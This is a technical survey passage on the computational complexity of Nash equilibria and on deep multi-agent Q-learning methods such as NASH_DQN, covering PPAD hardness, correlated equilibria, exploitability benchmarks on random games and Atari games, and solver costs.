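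They tested the method on five zero-sum games: pursuit on three sizes of grid, Littman's soccer game, and a sequential version of rock-paper-scissors. For each state, they checked how close the learned policies were to equilibrium by computing the exact value and each player's best response. In most of the games, the method reached equilibrium in slightly more states than minimax-Q did, and in significantly less computing time. They also compared starting from uniform priors with starting from strategies learned in a similar game, and they give running times in seconds only for this comparison. On the smallest pursuit grid, starting from learned strategies cut the time to reach equilibrium in 90% of states from 1,200 seconds to 600. On the largest, it cut the time to reach 80% from 7,200 seconds to 3,600.

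The advantage over minimax-Q probably depends on the software. Guan and colleagues solved the linear programs with a general-purpose Python routine, which has a lot of overhead on small matrices, so a specialized solver would narrow the gap. Their convergence proof also assumes that equilibrium strategies change only slightly when the Q-values do. This assumption can fail even in zero-sum games, because when two actions are almost tied, a tiny change can shift all the probability from one to the other. They left general-sum games to future work.

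### Two players with different interests

In a general-sum game, agent 1 can't assume that agent 2 is trying to hurt it. Agent 1's best strategy depends on agent 2's, which depends on agent 1's, and no single linear program captures both. At equilibrium, every action a player uses must be a best reply to the other player's strategy.

Given the set of actions each player uses, a solver can find the probabilities from linear equations. But it has to search for the right sets, and the number of combinations grows from $15 \times 15 = 225$ with four actions per player to about a trillion with twenty.

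The usual method for these games is the Lemke-Howson algorithm, which Carlton Lemke and Joseph Howson published in 1964. It moves through the combinations along a path, changing one thing at a time. Each move is called a pivot, as in the simplex method for linear programs. In a pivot, one player brings a new action into its mix, and increases it until either another of the opponent's actions becomes a best reply or one of the player's own actions drops out. The other player then adjusts in response. In the original, general-sum game between the monitor and the intruder, the path has four pivots:

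1. The monitor starts with channel A. The intruder's best reply is B.
2. The intruder takes up B. The monitor's best reply is now B.
3. The monitor adds B to its mix until the intruder is indifferent between the channels, which happens at half and half.
4. The intruder adds A until the monitor is indifferent, which happens when the intruder picks A a third of the time.

Every action in use is now a best reply, so the algorithm stops. If there are no ties, the path never revisits a point, and there are finitely many points, so it always reaches an equilibrium. But Rahul Savani and Bernhard von Stengel constructed games in which the number of pivots grows exponentially with the number of actions, whichever action the algorithm starts from. Many ordinary games have short paths, though, and the stage game between two transmitters with four power levels is too small for the worst case to matter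 much.

### Three or more players

With two players, each player's expected payoff from an action is a weighted sum of the other player's probabilities. With three, it contains products of two players' probabilities, so the equations for an equilibrium are no longer linear and their solutions may be irrational numbers.

Suppose three transmitters share a channel. Sending costs 1 and earns 2 if nobody else sends, while waiting earns nothing. If all three send with the same probability $p$, each is indifferent between sending and waiting when $2(1-p)^2 = 1$, so $p = 1 - 1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.293. This number is irrational, so a computer can't write it exactly as a fraction. This game also has simpler equilibria, such as one transmitter always sending while the others wait, but in some three-player games every equilibrium involves irrational probabilities. Solvers therefore look for an approximate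 equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a small amount $\varepsilon$ by switching strategies.

The size of the game is another problem. With ten nodes and four actions each, the stage game has about ten million payoffs, which the solver has to read at every update. Each node can use any of 15 nonempty subsets of its actions, so there are $15^{10}$, or about 580 billion, combinations of subsets, and each combination gives a system of polynomial equations.

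### Why the problem is PPAD-complete and not NP-hard

Complexity theory captures the difficulty of finding an equilibrium with the class PPAD, which Christos Papadimitriou introduced in the early 1990s. PPAD is defined by a problem called End of the Line, set in a directed graph where every point has at most one arrow in and one arrow out. You are given the start of a line, a point with an arrow out but none in. That line must end somewhere, and the task is to find its end or any other endpoint in the graph. The graph may have exponentially many points, and it is described only by a pair of small circuits that compute the next and previous points on a line. Following the arrows always works, but it may take exponentially many steps. The Lemke-Howson algorithm follows a line of this kind.

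PPAD contains every problem that can be translated efficiently into End of the Line. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding a Nash equilibrium with three players is PPAD-complete. They allowed a small error because the exact probabilities can be irrational. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng extended the result to two players. A polynomial-time algorithm for either case would therefore solve every problem in PPAD in polynomial time, including finding fixed points of continuous functions, for which researchers have found no fast algorithm in decades.

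Some papers on deep multi-agent learning say instead that finding a Nash equilibrium is NP-hard. This is almost certainly wrong. A Nash equilibrium always exists, and a proposed one is easy to check. Deciding whether a logical formula can be satisfied is an NP-hard problem. If finding an equilibrium were also NP-hard, we could turn any formula into a game and use any equilibrium of that game to determine whether the formula can be satisfied. For every unsatisfiable formula, an equilibrium of its game would then be a short proof that the formula is unsatisfiable. NP would therefore equal coNP, which few complexity theorists believe.

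The mistake probably comes from a 1989 result about a different problem. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel showed that it is NP-hard to decide whether a game has an equilibrium with an extra property, such as giving the players at least a certain payoff. This matters for Nash Q-learning because agents need a shared rule for choosing among equilibria. If the rule is to choose the equilibrium with the largest total payoff, the problem becomes NP-hard instead of PPAD-complete.

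### Approximation helps only a little

A learning algorithm already works with estimated payoffs, so it might settle for an approximate equilibrium. According to Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, the best polynomial-time guarantee for two players is an error of about 0.31 when payoffs are between 0 and 1. For three players it is 0.5, and it approaches 1 as the number of players grows, a bound that any set of strategies meets.

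An error of 0.31 is too large to be useful. In the power game between two transmitters, the payoffs ran from 1 to 8, and when both used low power, each could gain 2 by switching to high. If the payoffs are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, that gain is 0.29, which is less than 0.31. Low power for both would therefore count as an approximate equilibrium, even though low power is each transmitter's worse choice whatever the other does.

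For a smaller fixed error $\varepsilon$, the best known method for two players searches for an approximate equilibrium in which each player mixes evenly over a short list of actions, with repeats allowed. Such an equilibrium always exists. If each player has $N$ actions, the list needs about $(\log N)/\varepsilon^2$ entries, so trying every list takes about $N^{(\log N)/\varepsilon^2}$ steps. This grows faster than any polynomial in $N$, though more slowly than an exponential. Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, showed that for some fixed error this is essentially the best possible, assuming that End of the Line takes exponential time (an assumption called ETH for PPAD). Golowich (2026), in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, extended the result to errors that shrink as the game grows,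 and found that the factor of $1/\varepsilon^2$ in the exponent can't be improved either.

Equilibria can be hard to find even when players interact in a sparse network that has a compact description. Rubinstein (2015), in *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium*, proved that finding an approximate Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete for some fixed error, even when every player has two actions and interacts in pairs with at most three neighbours.

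Assuming ETH for PPAD, Deng and colleagues showed in October 2026 that for any fixed error below 1, there is a fixed number of players for which no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximate equilibrium with that error. This holds even if some fixed fraction of the players may be far from their best replies.

### What changed in 2026

No one has proved that PPAD is hard. If P equalled NP, any solution that is easy to check, including an equilibrium, would also be easy to find, so a proof that PPAD is hard would also prove that P does not equal NP. Whether P equals NP was still an open question in December 2026, according to *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog, Computational Complexity.

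Two results that AI developers announced in 2026 bear on the assumptions behind these theorems. The first concerns the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which holds that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. Preprints by OpenAI and by Anthropic's Claude each report a faster algorithm that would refute the hypothesis. Deng and colleagues explain that these algorithms do not directly contradict ETH for PPAD, because they reduce the exponent only by polylogarithmic factors, which ETH for PPAD already allows.

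The second result would strengthen the case for hardness. Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein (2015), in *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?*, conjectured that it is PPAD-hard even to find strategies that leave nearly all players with very little to gain by switching. This conjecture is known as PCP for PPAD, and OpenAI has announced a proof of it. Golowich's bound assumes both the conjecture and ETH for PPAD, so if the proof holds, the bound depends only on ETH for PPAD.

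### Correlated equilibria of a stage game

Since a Nash equilibrium is so hard to find, an obvious alternative is to solve each stage game for something looser. In a correlated equilibrium, a shared random signal picks a joint action and tells each agent only its own part, and no agent gains by disobeying after seeing its part. (In a coarse correlated equilibrium, an agent has to decide whether to ignore the signal before seeing it.) If $p(\mathbf{a})$ is the probability that the signal picks joint action $\mathbf{a}$, the condition for each agent $i$ and each pair of its actions $a_i$ and $a_i'$ is

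$$\sum_{\mathbf{a}_{-i}} p(a_i, \mathbf{a}_{-i})\,\big[\,Q_i(s, a_i, \mathbf{a}_{-i}) - Q_i(s, a_i', \mathbf{a}_{-i})\,\big] \ge 0.$$

The bracket is what agent $i$ loses by playing $a_i'$ when told to play $a_i$. The condition is linear because each joint action has a single unknown probability, whereas in a Nash equilibrium that probability is a product of the agents' separate unknown probabilities. A linear program can therefore find a correlated equilibrium for any number of agents.

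Amy Greenwald and Keith Hall used this linear program in correlated-Q, a 2003 variant of Nash Q-learning that replaces the Nash equilibrium with a correlated equilibrium. Finding the equilibrium with the highest total payoff is NP-hard for Nash equilibria, but the program can do it for correlated equilibria with little extra computation because the total payoff is also linear. However, the program has one unknown for every joint action. With ten nodes and four actions each, every update requires solving a program with 120 incentive constraints and about a million unknowns.

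### An easy stage game can belong to a hard stochastic game

Correlated-Q makes each update tractable, but it may still fail to converge to an equilibrium of the whole stochastic game. In *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games*, Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford (2022) worked out how hard it is to compute a Nash equilibrium of the whole game when all rewards and transition probabilities are known. They compared games where all agents act at once with turn-based games, where only one agent chooses at each state.

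| | All agents act at once | Turn-based | Turn-based, local rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finite horizon, policy may depend on the time step | PPAD-complete | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Infinite horizon, policy depends only on the state | PPAD-complete | PPAD-complete | Polynomial |

In the last column, each agent receives rewards at only one state, which it controls, and they always have the same sign.

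In a finite game, the agents can work backwards from the last step, where the stage games contain only immediate rewards because there is no future. Solving those games gives the values for the step before, and so on back to the start. Solving the whole game is then about as hard as solving its stage games. An infinite game has no last step to start from. If the policy must also be stationary, meaning that it depends only on the current state, the values at each state depend on the strategies at the other states, which in turn depend on the values.

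The turn-based column separates the two sources of difficulty. When only one agent has a choice, the stage game's equilibrium is that agent's best action, so the Nash operator takes no more computation than the maximum in ordinary Q-learning. Yet finding a stationary equilibrium of the full game is still PPAD-hard, even when each agent controls a single state and has nonzero rewards in at most four states. If Nash Q-learning always converged quickly with these simple updates, it would solve a PPAD-hard problem in polynomial time. So even an instant stage-game solver would not be enough to make Nash Q-learning efficient in general.

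A shared signal doesn't help in turn-based games, because only one agent acts at a time. Coarse correlated equilibria are then the same as Nash equilibria, so stationary coarse correlated equilibria are also hard to find. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, showed that they are hard to find even with two players, a discount factor of 1/2 and a fixed error. Their result needed no extra conjecture for equilibria that must hold from every state, but it assumed the PCP for PPAD conjecture for equilibria that only have to hold on average over the starting states.

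The hardness disappears if the policy can depend on the time step. Discounting makes rewards in the distant future count for very little, so the agents can plan for about $\log(1/\varepsilon)/(1-\gamma)$ steps and play anything after that. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this is 46 steps. They can then find a coarse correlated equilibrium by working backwards from the last step, but they must store 46 policies instead of one. Daskalakis and colleagues gave an algorithm that learns such policies from experience, and the number of samples it needs does not grow exponentially with the number of agents.

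### Learning independently doesn't remove the difficulty

V-learning avoids the solver, but its guarantee covers only the mixture of past policies that the agents replay after training, using a shared random seed. It would be simpler if the agents' play during training were already good enough. The usual test is regret, the difference between the reward an agent received and the reward it could have received by following the best single policy throughout. In a one-shot game played repeatedly, standard algorithms drive every agent's average regret towards zero.

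Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023), in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, proved that nothing similar is possible for Markov games in general:

- With two players whose policies depend only on the current state and step, no polynomial-time algorithm can make every player's average regret vanish, unless PPAD problems have polynomial-time algorithms.
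- With three players, this extends to policies that use the whole history of the episode, under the slightly stronger assumption that randomized algorithms can't solve PPAD problems quickly either.
- With $m$ players and an unknown game, any algorithm needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with $m$, however much computing power it has.

The first two limits hold even when a central program knows the whole game and chooses everyone's policies. The proof works by showing that an algorithm that beat these limits could also be used to compute Nash equilibria of one-shot games. Suppose the agents' play over training is a mixture of a fairly small number of policies, in each of which the agents randomize independently. In a game with many steps, a player can watch the early steps, work out which policies the others are probably using in this episode, and respond to them. If no player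 can gain this way, some of the play must already be close to a Nash equilibrium, which is hard to find.

This explains why V-learning needs its shared seed. Its policies during training depend only on the state and step, and it runs in polynomial time, so by the first result they can't have vanishing regret in general if PPAD is hard. Foster and colleagues note that the barrier disappears if each agent is compared only with fixed policies that ignore the history, but an agent that passes this weaker test could still gain by remembering what its neighbours did earlier in the episode.

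## What changes when a neural network replaces the Q-table but the solver stays?

Two-player zero-sum stage games are the easiest to solve, so they are a natural place to replace Nash Q-learning's table with a neural network and keep its solver. Ding, Su and colleagues (2022) did this in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Finding Non-Exploitable Strategies* by combining Nash Q-learning with the deep Q-network (DQN), which Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues introduced in 2013 to train a single agent on Atari games. The resulting algorithm, NASH_DQN, can handle far more states than any table, but it calls the solver much more often than tabular Nash Q-learning does.

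### How NASH_DQN works

The Q-network is a function $Q_\phi(s,a,b)$ with weights $\phi$. It takes a description of the state and outputs an $A \times B$ matrix with one value for each pair of actions. Because the game is zero-sum, a single network serves both players.

Two other parts come from DQN. The replay buffer stores the most recent 100,000 transitions, each consisting of a state, the two actions, the reward and the next state. The target network is an older copy of the Q-network, with weights $\phi^{\text{target}}$. At every step of play, the algorithm does the following:

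1. With probability $\epsilon$, it picks both players' actions at random. Otherwise it solves the matrix $Q_\phi(s)$ for an equilibrium and draws each player's action from its equilibrium strategy.
2. It observes the reward and the next state, and adds the transition to the buffer.
3. It draws a random sample of old transitions from the buffer, called a minibatch.
4. For each transition in the minibatch, it runs the next state $s'$ through the target network, solves the resulting matrix for equilibrium strategies $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\nu$, and computes the target $y = r + \gamma\,\hat\mu^\top Q_{\phi^{\text{target}}}(s')\,\hat\nu$. If the game ended there, the target is just the reward.
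5. It adjusts $\phi$ by gradient descent to reduce the sum of the squared errors $(y - Q_\phi(s,a,b))^2$.
6. After every 1,000 updates, it copies $\phi$ into the target network.

The product $\hat\mu^\top Q\,\hat\nu$ is the average of the matrix entries, weighted by how often the players choose them. It is the Nash operator from the tabular algorithm, applied to the network's output.

Suppose the target network's matrix at $s'$ is the zero-sum game between the monitor and the intruder, with 4 for a match on channel A, 2 for a match on channel B and 0 otherwise. At equilibrium, both players choose A a third of the time, so the value is $4 \times \tfrac{1}{9} + 2 \times \tfrac{4}{9} = \tfrac{4}{3}$. With a reward of 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the target is 2.32. If the Q-network outputs 2.00 for the earlier state and actions, gradient descent moves that output towards 2.32.

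This update would change only one entry in a table, but a network uses the same weights to produce every value, so the update also changes the values of other action pairs and other states. Sharing weights lets the network estimate values for states it has never seen, but it also means that one bad target can damage many estimates.

The buffer and the target network both make training steadier, though neither guarantees that it converges. Consecutive moments in a game are very similar, so a network trained on them in order would keep fitting to whatever had just happened. Random samples from the buffer reduce this problem by mixing old and new situations. Without the target network, every update would also move the targets for the next one.

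NASH_DQN becomes a form of Nash value iteration if a full table replaces the network, each update minimizes the error over the whole buffer, and the target network copies the weights after every update. Nash value iteration estimates the rules of the game from data and solves the stage games backwards. It provably finds an approximate equilibrium in a polynomial number of steps, but only if it explores optimistically, as the improved version of Nash Q-learning by Bai and colleagues does. NASH_DQN explores with random actions, so the proof doesn't cover it even with a table.

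Ding and colleagues compared several solver packages on 1,000 random 6-by-6 matrices and chose ECOS, which solved them all and took 1.5 milliseconds per matrix. PuLP, another linear-programming package, took 20 milliseconds, so the choice of software alone can make the equilibrium step about 13 times slower.

### Adding an exploiter during training

Random actions are an inefficient way to find the weak points of a strategy. Ding and colleagues therefore tried a variant, NASH_DQN_EXPLOITER, in which the second player looks for weaknesses in the first. It has its own network, $\tilde{Q}_\psi$, which estimates what the first player's current strategy earns against the best possible reply. The first player still plays the equilibrium strategy $\hat\mu$ from the main network. The second player chooses the action that minimizes the first player's expected payoff according to $\tilde{Q}_\psi$.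 The target for the second network is

$$\tilde{y} = r + \gamma \min_b \hat\mu^\top \tilde{Q}_{\psi^{\text{target}}}(s', \cdot, b).$$

This takes a minimum over columns where the main target needs an equilibrium, so the second network adds almost nothing to the solver's work.

Suppose the main network wrongly estimates the payoff of a match at 3 on either channel. The monitor then chooses each channel half the time. If the exploiter's network has the correct payoffs of 4 on A and 2 on B, it predicts that the monitor will average 2 when the intruder is on A and 1 when the intruder is on B. The intruder therefore goes to B, and the buffer fills with transitions that show the true payoff of a match there. As the main network corrects its estimate, the monitor moves towards choosing B two thirds of the time, and the intruder's advantage disappears.

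The variant trains only the first player to play an equilibrium. The second player's strategy is a reply to one particular opponent, so another opponent might easily beat it.

### Two games with known equilibria

The first tests used two randomly generated games. The smaller has three states, three actions per player and three steps per episode, and the larger has six of each. If each step has its own table, the two games need only 81 and 1,296 entries, so neither needs a neural network. The games are useful as tests because their exact equilibria are known.

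Ding and colleagues compared their two algorithms with four others, which all use DQN to train a best response to some version of the opponent. Self-play trains against the opponent's latest policy, and fictitious self-play against an even mixture of its past policies. Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) trains against a network that imitates the opponent's average past behaviour. Policy space response oracles (PSRO) keeps a growing collection of policies for each player. It solves the matrix game whose actions are these policies, then trains a new policy against the opponent's equilibrium mixture.

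Ding and colleagues trained each method for 50,000 episodes, froze its policy, and then trained a new DQN agent against it for 30,000 episodes. Littman tested minimax-Q with challengers in much the same way in 1994. Exploitability is how far the frozen player's reward falls below its equilibrium value, $V^*$. If the new agent earns $R$, the frozen player gets $-R$, so the exploitability is $V^* + R$. The $V^*$ term is needed because the random games favour one side. In the larger game, $V^*$ is −0.131 and the new agent earned 0.148 against NASH_DQN, so the exploitability is 0.017.

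Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a Princeton dissertation, gives the results in this form:

| Method | Smaller game | Larger game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-play | 0.448 | 1.239 |
| Fictitious self-play | 0.379 | 0.694 |
| NFSP | 0.317 | 0.379 |
| PSRO | 0.134 | 0.569 |
| NASH_DQN | 0.096 | 0.017 |
| NASH_DQN_EXPLOITER | 0.020 | 0.071 |
| Exact equilibrium | −0.027 | −0.082 |

The last row is a check on the test. An exact equilibrium has an exploitability of zero, so the negative numbers come from chance and from the exploiter's failure to learn a perfect response. If the exploiter fell equally short against NASH_DQN in the larger game, the true figure would be about 0.10, still far below the figures for the other four methods.

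In the smaller game, the difference between NASH_DQN and PSRO is 0.038, which is too small to mean much. The exploiter's reward had a standard deviation of about 1.1 across episodes, so over 1,000 test episodes each average has a standard error of about 0.035, and the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.05. In the larger game, the difference is 0.55, or about nine standard errors. These standard errors cover only chance during the test, and a second training run could differ by more.

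NASH_DQN also learned faster in the smaller game. Its exploitability had fallen to 0.109 after 10,000 episodes and hardly changed after that. PSRO was at 0.373 after 10,000 episodes and 0.416 after 40,000, and got close to NASH_DQN only at the final checkpoint.

Ding and colleagues argue that the other methods are slower because they treat the whole game as one large matrix game between policies. The number of possible policies grows exponentially with the number of states and steps, whereas Nash Q-learning breaks the problem into one small game per state. The results fit this explanation, since most of the other methods got worse in the larger game and NASH_DQN did not. However, the evidence comes from only two games, and random games have no structure that a best-response method could use.

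### Six video games

The larger tests used five two-player Atari games (Boxing, Double Dunk, Pong, Surround and Tennis) and a volleyball game called Slime Volley. For the Atari games, the network's input was the console's 128 bytes of memory. Those bytes can take $2^{1024}$ values, about $10^{308}$, so a table indexed by them is infeasible, even though most of the values never occur in play. An Atari joystick with one button allows at most 18 actions per player, so the network needs at most 324 outputs, one for each pair of actions. A network of the size that Ding and colleagues used has roughly 100,000 weights.

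The games are symmetric, so each player's equilibrium value is zero and the exploiter's reward directly estimates exploitability. A positive reward means the exploiter found a way to win. Each exploiter trained for 10,000 episodes, and each figure below is the highest point on an exploiter's smoothed learning curve.

| Method | Pong | Boxing | Double Dunk | Surround |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
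| Self-play | 4.84 | 68.89 | 5.75 | 1.64 |
| Fictitious self-play | 5.34 | 89.30 | 6.03 | 1.77 |
| NFSP | 3.59 | 27.63 | 2.61 | 1.32 |
| PSRO | 5.02 | 85.20 | 6.95 | 1.71 |
| NASH_DQN | −1.72 | −74.57 | −0.25 | 1.03 |
| NASH_DQN_EXPLOITER | 0.43 | 36.92 | 1.76 | 1.33 |

NASH_DQN did best in all four of these games and in Tennis. In Surround, however, the exploiter beat every method. Slime Volley was easy enough that self-play and PSRO scored about zero, slightly better than NASH_DQN's 0.20. The variant trained with an exploiter did worse than plain NASH_DQN in every game except Slime Volley, and worse than NFSP in Boxing.

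In Boxing, for example, this test exposed a weakness in self-play, which sometimes produced a boxer that stayed in a corner and avoided all contact. This can work against an opponent that has never learned to look there, but the exploiter soon learned to reach the corner and land punches. NASH_DQN's boxer approached its opponent and fought.

The exact numbers are less reliable than the ranking. Ding and colleagues cut every episode off at 300 steps to save time, so the agents never had to plan for a full game. The agents also read the console's memory, which is easier than learning from the screen. The main text describes the figures as results for each method's best model, but the appendix calls them averages over all runs and gives different figures for the best models. In those, NASH_DQN scores −3.34 in Pong and −55.47 in Boxing, while the dissertation has −3.34 and −90.25. If the main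 text is right, choosing the best models favours methods whose results vary a lot, and in Pong NASH_DQN's results varied more than those of any of the other four methods. Still, NASH_DQN is well ahead of those four in Pong and Boxing in all three sets of results.

### What a trained opponent can measure

True exploitability can't be negative in a symmetric game, because an exploiter could always copy the policy it faces and break even on average. In Boxing, the exploiter scored −74.57 against NASH_DQN. That score shows how badly the exploiter played, not how much a good opponent could win against NASH_DQN.

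A best response earns at least as much as any opponent that a learning algorithm finds, so the exploiter's reward is, apart from noise, a lower bound on exploitability. A large positive reward shows that a policy has a weakness, but a reward near or below zero may only mean that the exploiter needed more training or a better algorithm. The random games could include the exact equilibrium as a check, but nobody knows it for Boxing.

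Ding and colleagues partly dealt with this by training exploiters five times as long, for 50,000 episodes, in five of the games. In four of them, the models they tested were still hard to exploit. In Double Dunk, the exploiter eventually won, although NASH_DQN had scored −0.25 in the shorter test, so a score just below zero doesn't show that a policy is unexploitable. Each side in Double Dunk controls a team of two, and Ding and colleagues suggest that the policies may have needed longer training. They also repeated the Boxing test without the 300-step limit, and NASH_DQN again did best.

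Ding and three co-authors later tested policies against stronger exploiters in FightLadder, a benchmark published in 2024 and included in the dissertation. FightLadder is a set of two-player fighting games, such as Street Fighter, in which agents learn from the screen. The researchers trained policies with five multi-agent methods, including PSRO, and then trained exploiters with PPO, a standard single-agent algorithm, until the exploiters stopped improving. The exploiters won between 88% and 100% of their games against every policy, whereas an equilibrium policy would have held them to about half.

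League training, which DeepMind developed for StarCraft II, produced the policy with the highest match rating among the trained agents. Its exploiters still won about 94% of the time. Human players also beat the trained policies fairly consistently with a simple strategy of defending and kicking low at the right moment. A policy can therefore be the strongest in a large group and still have weaknesses that none of the others has found. The FightLadder tests did not include NASH_DQN, so they don't show whether it would do better.

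### The solver's share of the work

Tabular Nash Q-learning solves one stage game for each update, and usually another to choose the next actions. NASH_DQN solves one for every transition in the minibatch, which had 128 transitions in the video game experiments. The network uses far less memory than a table, but each update requires solving about a hundred times as many stage games.

The published algorithm and settings give a rough estimate of the total. Training ran for 50,000 episodes of up to 300 steps, or up to 15 million steps. If the program updates the network at every step, as the algorithm is written, it solves

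$$50{,}000 \times 300 \times 128 \approx 1.9 \text{ billion}$$

stage games to compute its targets, plus around 10 million to choose actions. At 1.5 milliseconds each, this would take about 33 days on a single processor core. Ding and colleagues used a server with 192 cores, which could in principle finish in about four hours if it divided the work perfectly. The estimate could be too high, because some episodes end early and the actual program may update less often. It could also be too low for games with 18 actions per player, because the timing is for 6-by-6 matrices.

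By this estimate, NASH_DQN needs about 190 milliseconds per step just for solving if it solves one matrix at a time, while a whole step of tabular Nash Q-learning took 3.6 milliseconds in the grid test by Prasad and colleagues.

In small games, a program can avoid some of this work by storing the solver's solutions. With a minibatch of 640, training on the larger random game calls the solver up to 192 million times. But that game has at most 36 different stage games, one for each state and step, and the target network changes only about 300 times during training. With stored solutions, computing the targets would take fewer than 11,000 calls. Storing solutions would help much less in a video game, where exactly the same state seldom recurs.

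Another option is to give up some accuracy for speed by using multiplicative weights, a method that repeatedly shifts probability towards actions that have done well. It can process many matrices in parallel and is sometimes faster than ECOS. But Ding and colleagues found that solver accuracy was critical, especially in long games. One reason is that every target contains the solver's error, and bootstrapping passes it to earlier states. In the worst case, an error of $\delta$ in each stage game's value adds up to $\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)$, which is $99\,\delta$ when $\gamma = 0.99$.

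The solver is still needed after training because the network outputs payoffs, so an agent has to solve a matrix game every time it acts. A delay of 1.5 milliseconds doesn't matter in Pong, but a busy router may handle thousands of packets in that time. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that repeated solving "leads to large computational costs" during both training and play, and they leave for future work networks that output a policy directly.

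All of this applies to two-player zero-sum stage games, which are the easiest kind to solve. With general-sum rewards, computing a Nash equilibrium would be PPAD-hard, and the network's output layer would grow exponentially with the number of players.

### Related methods up to 2026

Ding and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had formally proposed NASH_DQN before, though similar methods existed. Yuanheng Zhu and Dongbin Zhao published a minimax Q-network for two-player zero-sum games in 2020. In 2021, Anton Bakhtin and colleagues used deep Nash value iteration to play a version of the board game Diplomacy that has no negotiation, but their method works only when the rules are known and there are no chance events.

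Gautam, Mandal and Bhatnagar (2025), in *Deep SOR Minimax Q-learning for Two-player Zero-sum Game*, build on Zhu and Zhao's method and try to speed it up. They keep the matrix of outputs, the replay buffer, the target network and the linear program, but change the target to

$$y = w\,\big[\,r + \gamma\,v(s')\,\big] + (1-w)\,v(s),$$

where $v(s)$ is what the current policy earns from state $s$ against the worst reply. With $w = 1$ this is the usual target. With $w = 1.2$, the target overshoots: it moves 20% further from the old value of the state than the new evidence suggests. The technique, called successive over-relaxation, is an old way to speed up iterative calculations, and it can fail if $w$ is too large.

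The tests used Littman's soccer game and a game in which a guard tries to intercept an invader, each in a 49-state and a 121-state version. In soccer with 121 states, the final training loss fell from 0.177 with $w = 1$ to 0.021 with $w = 1.2$, but rose to 0.356 with $w = 2$. The best $w$ differed from game to game. The training loss only measures how closely the network matches its own targets, which change with $w$, so a lower loss doesn't show that the policy is closer to equilibrium. Gautam and colleagues did not report exploitability, although they could have computed it exactly in games this small. The method also doesn't reduce the solver's work per update, because it needs the policy at both the current and the next state of every transition.

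Becker and Sunberg (2025), in *Simultaneous AlphaZero*, change the solver. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves. When both players move at once, every position in the search is a matrix game, which Becker and Sunberg solve approximately with regret matching. An action's regret is how much more it would have earned so far than the strategy played. In each round, the players choose actions with probabilities proportional to their positive regrets. In a zero-sum game, the players' average strategies approach an equilibrium.

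With $|A|$ actions and payoffs that span a range of $\Delta$, the average regret after $T$ rounds is at most $\Delta\sqrt{|A|/T}$. For six actions and a range of 1, the bound guarantees an average regret of 0.01 only after 60,000 rounds. To save rounds, Becker and Sunberg train networks to predict the regrets and average strategies from earlier searches, and start the solver from those predictions. If the solver treats the earlier solution as worth $m$ rounds, then after $t$ further rounds the weighted average regret is at most

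$$\Delta\sqrt{\frac{|A|}{m+t}} \;+\; \frac{m}{m+t}\,\big(2\delta_u + \delta_R\big).$$

Here $\delta_u$ is the largest change in any payoff since the earlier solution, and $\delta_R$ is the largest error in the predicted regrets. The first term is what the solver would have if it had already completed $m$ rounds, and the second comes from starting with imperfect predictions.

Suppose there are six actions, the range is 1, and both $m$ and $t$ are 1,000. If the solver starts from zero, the bound after 1,000 rounds is 0.077. The network's predictions reduce it to 0.070 if $\delta_u$ and $\delta_R$ are both 0.01, but raise it to 0.085 if both are 0.02. The predictions therefore help only if they are quite accurate, but bad ones do no permanent harm because the second term also shrinks as the solver continues.

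The tests were a pursuit game between vehicles with a limited turning rate and a satellite-tracking task. Both have continuous states, so neither would fit in a table. Search with learned networks generally beat search without them in direct matches. The method still covers only two-player zero-sum games, and it requires a model in which each joint action leads to exactly one next state. A communication network with random packet arrivals doesn't meet that condition.

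## Can a neural network supply the equilibrium strategies without a solver?

By the estimate above, NASH_DQN solves about 1.9 billion stage games in one training run. Researchers have tried three ways to avoid this work. Some give the Q-function a form that makes the equilibrium one of the network's outputs. Others train a separate network for the strategies alongside the value network. Others train a network beforehand on many one-shot games so that it can predict an equilibrium of a new game in a single pass.

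### A Q-function with a built-in equilibrium

In *Deep Q-Learning for Nash Equilibria*, Casgrain, Ning and Jaimungal (2019) chose a form for the Q-function that removes the need for a solver. They call their method Nash-DQN, but it is quite different from NASH_DQN. It handles general-sum games with any number of agents, whose actions are real numbers, such as a transmission power or a trading rate, rather than choices from a list.

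They split each agent's Q-function into two parts:

$$Q_i(x,u) = V_i(x) + A_i(x,u).$$

Here $x$ is the state and $u$ contains every agent's action. $V_i(x)$ is the state's value to agent $i$ at equilibrium, and the advantage $A_i(x,u)$ is how much agent $i$'s return changes if the agents play $u$ now instead of their equilibrium actions. $A_i$ is quadratic in the differences between the agents' actions and their equilibrium actions. Neural networks output its coefficients, $V_i(x)$ and the equilibrium action $\mu_i(x)$.

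With two agents and one number per action, let $d_1 = u_1 - \mu_1(x)$ and $d_2 = u_2 - \mu_2(x)$. Agent 1's advantage is then

$$A_1 = -p_{11}d_1^2 - 2p_{12}d_1d_2 - p_{22}d_2^2 + \psi d_2, \qquad p_{11} > 0,$$

where all the coefficients depend on the state. There is no term in $d_1$ alone, because at equilibrium a small change in agent 1's own action must not help it. The term $\psi d_2$ is there because a change by agent 2 can still help or hurt agent 1.

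Differentiating shows that $\mu$ is an equilibrium:

$$\frac{\partial A_1}{\partial u_1} = -2p_{11}d_1 - 2p_{12}d_2.$$

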